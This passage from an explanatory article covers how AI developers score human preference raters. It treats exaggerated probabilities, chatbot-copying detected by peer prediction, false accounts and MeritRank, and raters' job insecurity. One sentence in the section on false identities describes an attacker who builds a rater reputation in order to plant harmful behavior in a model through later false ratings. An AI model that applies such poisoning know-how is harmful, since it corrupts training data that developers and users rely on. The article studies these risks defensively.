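To test this, the researchers had 35 buyers rate workers and 42 workers rate buyers on a three-point scale. Half of each group, roughly, used ordinary ratings and the rest used Boomerang. Everyone then made ten private choices, each time picking the best of three people they had rated. The researchers counted how many of these choices the earlier ratings predicted:

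| | Ordinary ratings | Boomerang |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' choices predicted, out of 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Workers' choices predicted, out of 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Top ratings that buyers gave, out of 21 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Top ratings that workers gave, out of 7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Buyers' ordinary ratings predicted choices only slightly better than guessing, which would get 3.3 out of ten right. Boomerang roughly doubled the improvement over guessing in both groups. Honesty may not explain the whole effect among buyers, because those using Boomerang also saw more work from the people they had rated highly. The participants had no long-term stake in the platform, and the effect could fade as the novelty wears off.

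In another experiment, 12 buyers decided whether to accept or reject work that the researchers had already checked. Buyers who knew that workers would see their rejection rates made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. Workers paid attention to these rates. When 40 workers had 15 minutes to earn as much as they could, they did 75% of their tasks for buyers who rejected no more than 3% of submissions.

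Those workers were protecting their pay, and raters would probably make similar choices to protect their scores. If they can skip comparisons, they have a reason to skip the hard ones, where even a careful rater is likely to lose points. The hard comparisons would then get the fewest ratings, although they are the ones the developer most needs rated.

### Exaggerated ratings

Raters who care about the result have a different reason to misreport. Suppose five people each state the probability that response A is better, and the developer averages their answers. Four say 50%, but the fifth believes it is 70%. If the fifth rater answers honestly, the average is 54%. Answering 100% instead raises the average to 60%, which is closer to what that rater believes.

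Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model this as a game with many rounds. In each round, raters state their probabilities, and the developer takes a weighted average and trains the model on it. The developer then learns from customers which response was really better and updates every rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

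The error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if A was better and 0 if it wasn't. The constant α determines how quickly weights fall. A rater who believes that A has a 70% chance of being better expects these squared errors:

| Stated probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 |

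A rater who exaggerates therefore has less influence later. If the rater's beliefs are accurate and α is 0.12, answering honestly leaves them with about three times as much weight after 100 rounds as always answering 100%.

Hao and Duan judge the developer by its regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the best single rater, whom nobody can identify in advance. They prove that with plain averaging, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so the developer never catches up with the best rater. The proof uses an extreme case in which one rater is always right and the others pull the average far from the truth. With N raters and the updated weights, regret grows only with the square root of T:

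regret ≤ 3 × √(T × ln(N) / 2)

For five raters, the limit is about 27 after 100 rounds and 270 after 10,000, or 0.27 and 0.027 per round. The limit of 0.27 is a weak guarantee, because a developer who ignored the raters and always answered 50% would have a squared error of only 0.25 per round. If rounds are weekly, as in one of Hao and Duan's examples, 100 rounds take almost two years. The method may do much better in practice than its guarantee.

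Taking the median, a common defense against exaggeration, fails in this model. Raters who want the developer to choose their answer do best by all giving the same number, whatever they believe.

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that customers reveal a single true preference for every comparison, so a rater whose taste differs from theirs loses weight for answering honestly. It also assumes that raters want as much total weight as possible. Someone who cares about only one topic could answer honestly for months, then use the accumulated weight to influence the results on that topic. Hao and Duan support the method with proofs and a simulation with randomly generated rater preferences and true answers, so it remains untested on people.

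### Scoring without known answers

Hao and Duan's rule works only if the developer eventually learns the right answer. Peer prediction is a way to score raters without it, by measuring how much one rater's answers reveal about another's. To avoid rewarding raters who call everything harmless, a standard version of peer prediction gives a bonus when two raters give the same answer to the same item, and a penalty when one rater's answer to an item matches the other's answer to a different item:

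score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

Two raters who call everything harmless always agree in both cases, so their score is zero. A rater can earn a positive score only if their answers vary with the items in the same way as the peer's do.

Raters who copy a chatbot also give answers that vary in the same way, so they can score very well. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The developer has a chatbot answer the items too, and the rule then calculates the penalty using only different items on which the chatbot gave the same answer.

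Suppose the chatbot picks A in half of all comparisons and B in the other half. Careful raters match the chatbot 60% of the time, whichever answer it gives, and match each other 80% of the time. Copiers always match the chatbot. Each pair of raters then gets these scores:

| Pair | Bonus | Ordinary penalty | Ordinary score | New penalty | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 52% | 0.28 |
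| Two copiers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |
| A careful rater and a copier | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 60% | 0 |

For two careful raters, the new penalty is 52%, because each picks A 60% of the time when the chatbot picks A, and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two raters who copy the chatbot always give matching answers on different items if the chatbot gave the same answer to both, so their penalty cancels their bonus.

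With the ordinary rule, copying becomes the better strategy in this example once more than a third of the raters copy. The remaining careful raters would then have an incentive to copy too. Summarizing tasks on Mechanical Turk may already have reached that level of copying in 2023. With the new rule, copiers earn nothing, whoever their peer is.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on labels for social media comments and on the preference dataset MultiPref. They replaced up to 20% of the raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4. They also replaced up to 20% with raters who answered at random, and up to another 20% with raters who nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often a genuine rater scored higher than a simulated cheater. On MultiPref, the results were:

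| Scoring method | Average | Worst tenth of simulated crowds |
|---|---|---|
| New rule | 85% | 77% or less |
| Ordinary peer prediction | 70% | 43% or less |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 68% | 41% or less |
| Simple agreement | 65% | 40% or less |

A method that scores below 50% ranks cheaters above genuine raters more often than not. The new rule was the most robust, and the developer usually needed chatbot answers for only half the items to beat ordinary peer prediction. Dawid and Skene's method worked well when there were few copiers or when the copiers used different chatbots, because the copiers then stood out from the other raters.

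The new rule works less well if the copiers use a different chatbot from the developer's, because the developer's chatbot then accounts for less of their agreement with each other. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several chatbots and keeping the lowest score. Even copiers who use the same chatbot as the developer don't score exactly zero, since it can answer the same question differently each time. The rule is also weaker against people who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's. Catching them may require checking many items against known answers.

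A more basic problem arises when the chatbot is more accurate than the raters. If it gets a fact right and most raters share a misconception, the rule rewards the misconception, because that is what the raters have in common beyond the chatbot's answers. The researchers acknowledge this risk. Their experiments used GPT-4 and weaker models, and the problem is more likely with today's much stronger models when comparisons depend on facts.

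Some honest raters will also score badly. Those who agree with the chatbot on everything look like copiers, and those with unusual tastes score low because their answers do little to predict other raters' answers. In the MultiPref test, some of the original raters scored below the average cheater, although a few of them may have been cheating themselves. The experiments tested only whether the rule can detect cheaters. Nobody earned money under it, so the experiments don't show whether it would make people work harder.

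### False identities and newcomers

A reputation belongs to an account, and one person may have several accounts. If new accounts are free, a rater whose score falls below a newcomer's can start over with a new one. Starting newcomers near the bottom would remove that incentive, but honest newcomers might then get too little work to prove themselves.

Boomerang starts everyone at 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 3, just below the middle rating, so that a few bad ratings at the start don't shut people out. It also gives recent ratings more weight so that people can recover from mistakes. The starting score helps newcomers, but someone whose score has fallen to 1.5 would gain by opening a new account.

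One person can also use several accounts at once. Raters 1 and 2 in the earlier table of six comparisons always agreed, which let them decide every result under Dawid and Skene's method, and they might have been the same person. An attacker who wants to plant harmful behavior in a model could first build a good reputation so that later false ratings count for more.

A platform can make accounts harder to open by requiring identity documents, deposits or long entrance tests, but these requirements also burden honest people. Some lack the documents or have good reason not to give their names. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) describes how buyers use entry requirements and trial tasks to find good data and keep out "bad" workers. In a 2025 survey of American data workers for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 53% said they weren't paid for qualifying tests. People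 who can't afford to work unpaid are more likely to stay away, which probably makes the pool of raters less representative.

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) try to limit what false accounts, known as Sybils, can gain, rather than detect the accounts. Their system is for online communities without a central authority, where members rate each other's contributions. A program starts from a trusted member and follows these ratings at random from one member to another, with a fixed chance of stopping at each step. The more often it reaches a member, the higher that member's reputation.

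Suppose that chance is 40%, and an attacker with one genuinely endorsed account adds a long chain of false ones behind it. Each account in the chain gets only 60% as many visits as the one before, so the total, relative to the genuine account alone, is:

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 2.5

Even an endless chain earns at most 2.5 times what the genuine account earns alone. A second rule lowers the reputation of accounts that the program reaches almost entirely through one other member, as is typical of false accounts.

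Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks using almost three years of activity by 2,057 people on the forum of MakerDAO, a blockchain organization. The two rules limited the attacker's gains, but giving less weight to old feedback, as Boomerang does, increased those gains because the attacker could keep adding new accounts. A system that discounts old mistakes may therefore be easier to cheat.

MeritRank's second rule also disadvantages newcomers, since an honest person with a single endorsement looks much like a false account. The system would suit an open volunteer project better than a company's paid workforce, where raters don't usually endorse each other and the company can act as the central authority and check identities itself. Nasrulin and colleagues warn that copying such closed systems in an open community would reduce privacy.

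### Scores as a condition of work

For people who rate for a living, a bad score can mean losing their income. The Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers for their report and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The sample includes writers and content moderators as well as raters.

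Only 14% said their employer had made it completely clear how to remain in good standing. Suspensions had affected 31%, and 88% of those suspended received no pay while the suspension lasted. One Outlier worker got a notice about violating community guidelines, followed by what looked like a form letter from support. The worker went three months without work before a manager who knew them arranged a reinstatement. The worker concluded that an automated system had probably raised the flag for no good reason.

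Speed targets can make ratings worse. Of the 69% who had target times, more than half said the targets were often too short to do the work accurately. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the targets. A Telus worker said workers weren't paid for time beyond the target. One GlobalLogic rater said managers told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, instead of spending an hour on research. Pressure to work fast can thus lead to copying, which quality scores are supposed to catch.

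A score based on agreement also gives raters a reason to hide their opinions. In the earlier example of a group of seven and a group of three, an honest rater from the smaller group matched the inferred answers only 59% of the time. The same rater could reach about 95% by giving the answer they expected the larger group to choose. If all three did so, the ratings would look nearly unanimous, and no later analysis could recover the minority's views. Methods that detect minorities in the votes, or give them more weight, work only if raters vote honestly.

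It is unknown how often raters give such safe answers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity have no figures on it, but their interviews suggest why a rater might learn to predict the reviewer's judgment and answer accordingly. A former Outlier worker said that the company treated the projects as objective although they were subjective. This worker, an expert in business, was marked down by a reviewer who wasn't, and had to appeal. Managers often advised workers to raise their average with more good work instead of pursuing an appeal.

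Raters often can't discuss these problems publicly. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report on data work in Asia and Africa by the German development agency GIZ, finds that nondisclosure agreements routinely keep workers from reporting harm or seeking redress.

Platforms have reasons for monitoring raters and keeping some details secret. Prolific argues that checking whether participants are real and engaged has become essential now that people commit fraud both with and without AI. It cites the polling company YouGov, which had to retract a widely publicized study after finding that some respondents were fraudulent. According to Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed, the platform says it reveals little about suspensions because the information would help scammers. She objected that good workers shouldn't be punished in order to punish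 bad ones.

A gold question is useless once raters know the answer, so the platform's worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding every explanation. A platform could show suspended raters the ratings it objected to, retire those questions, and keep the others secret. AWU-CWA and TechEquity call for clear standards and quick, independent appeals. Appeals would also help the developer, because a rater who challenges a gold question may have found a mistake in the answer key.
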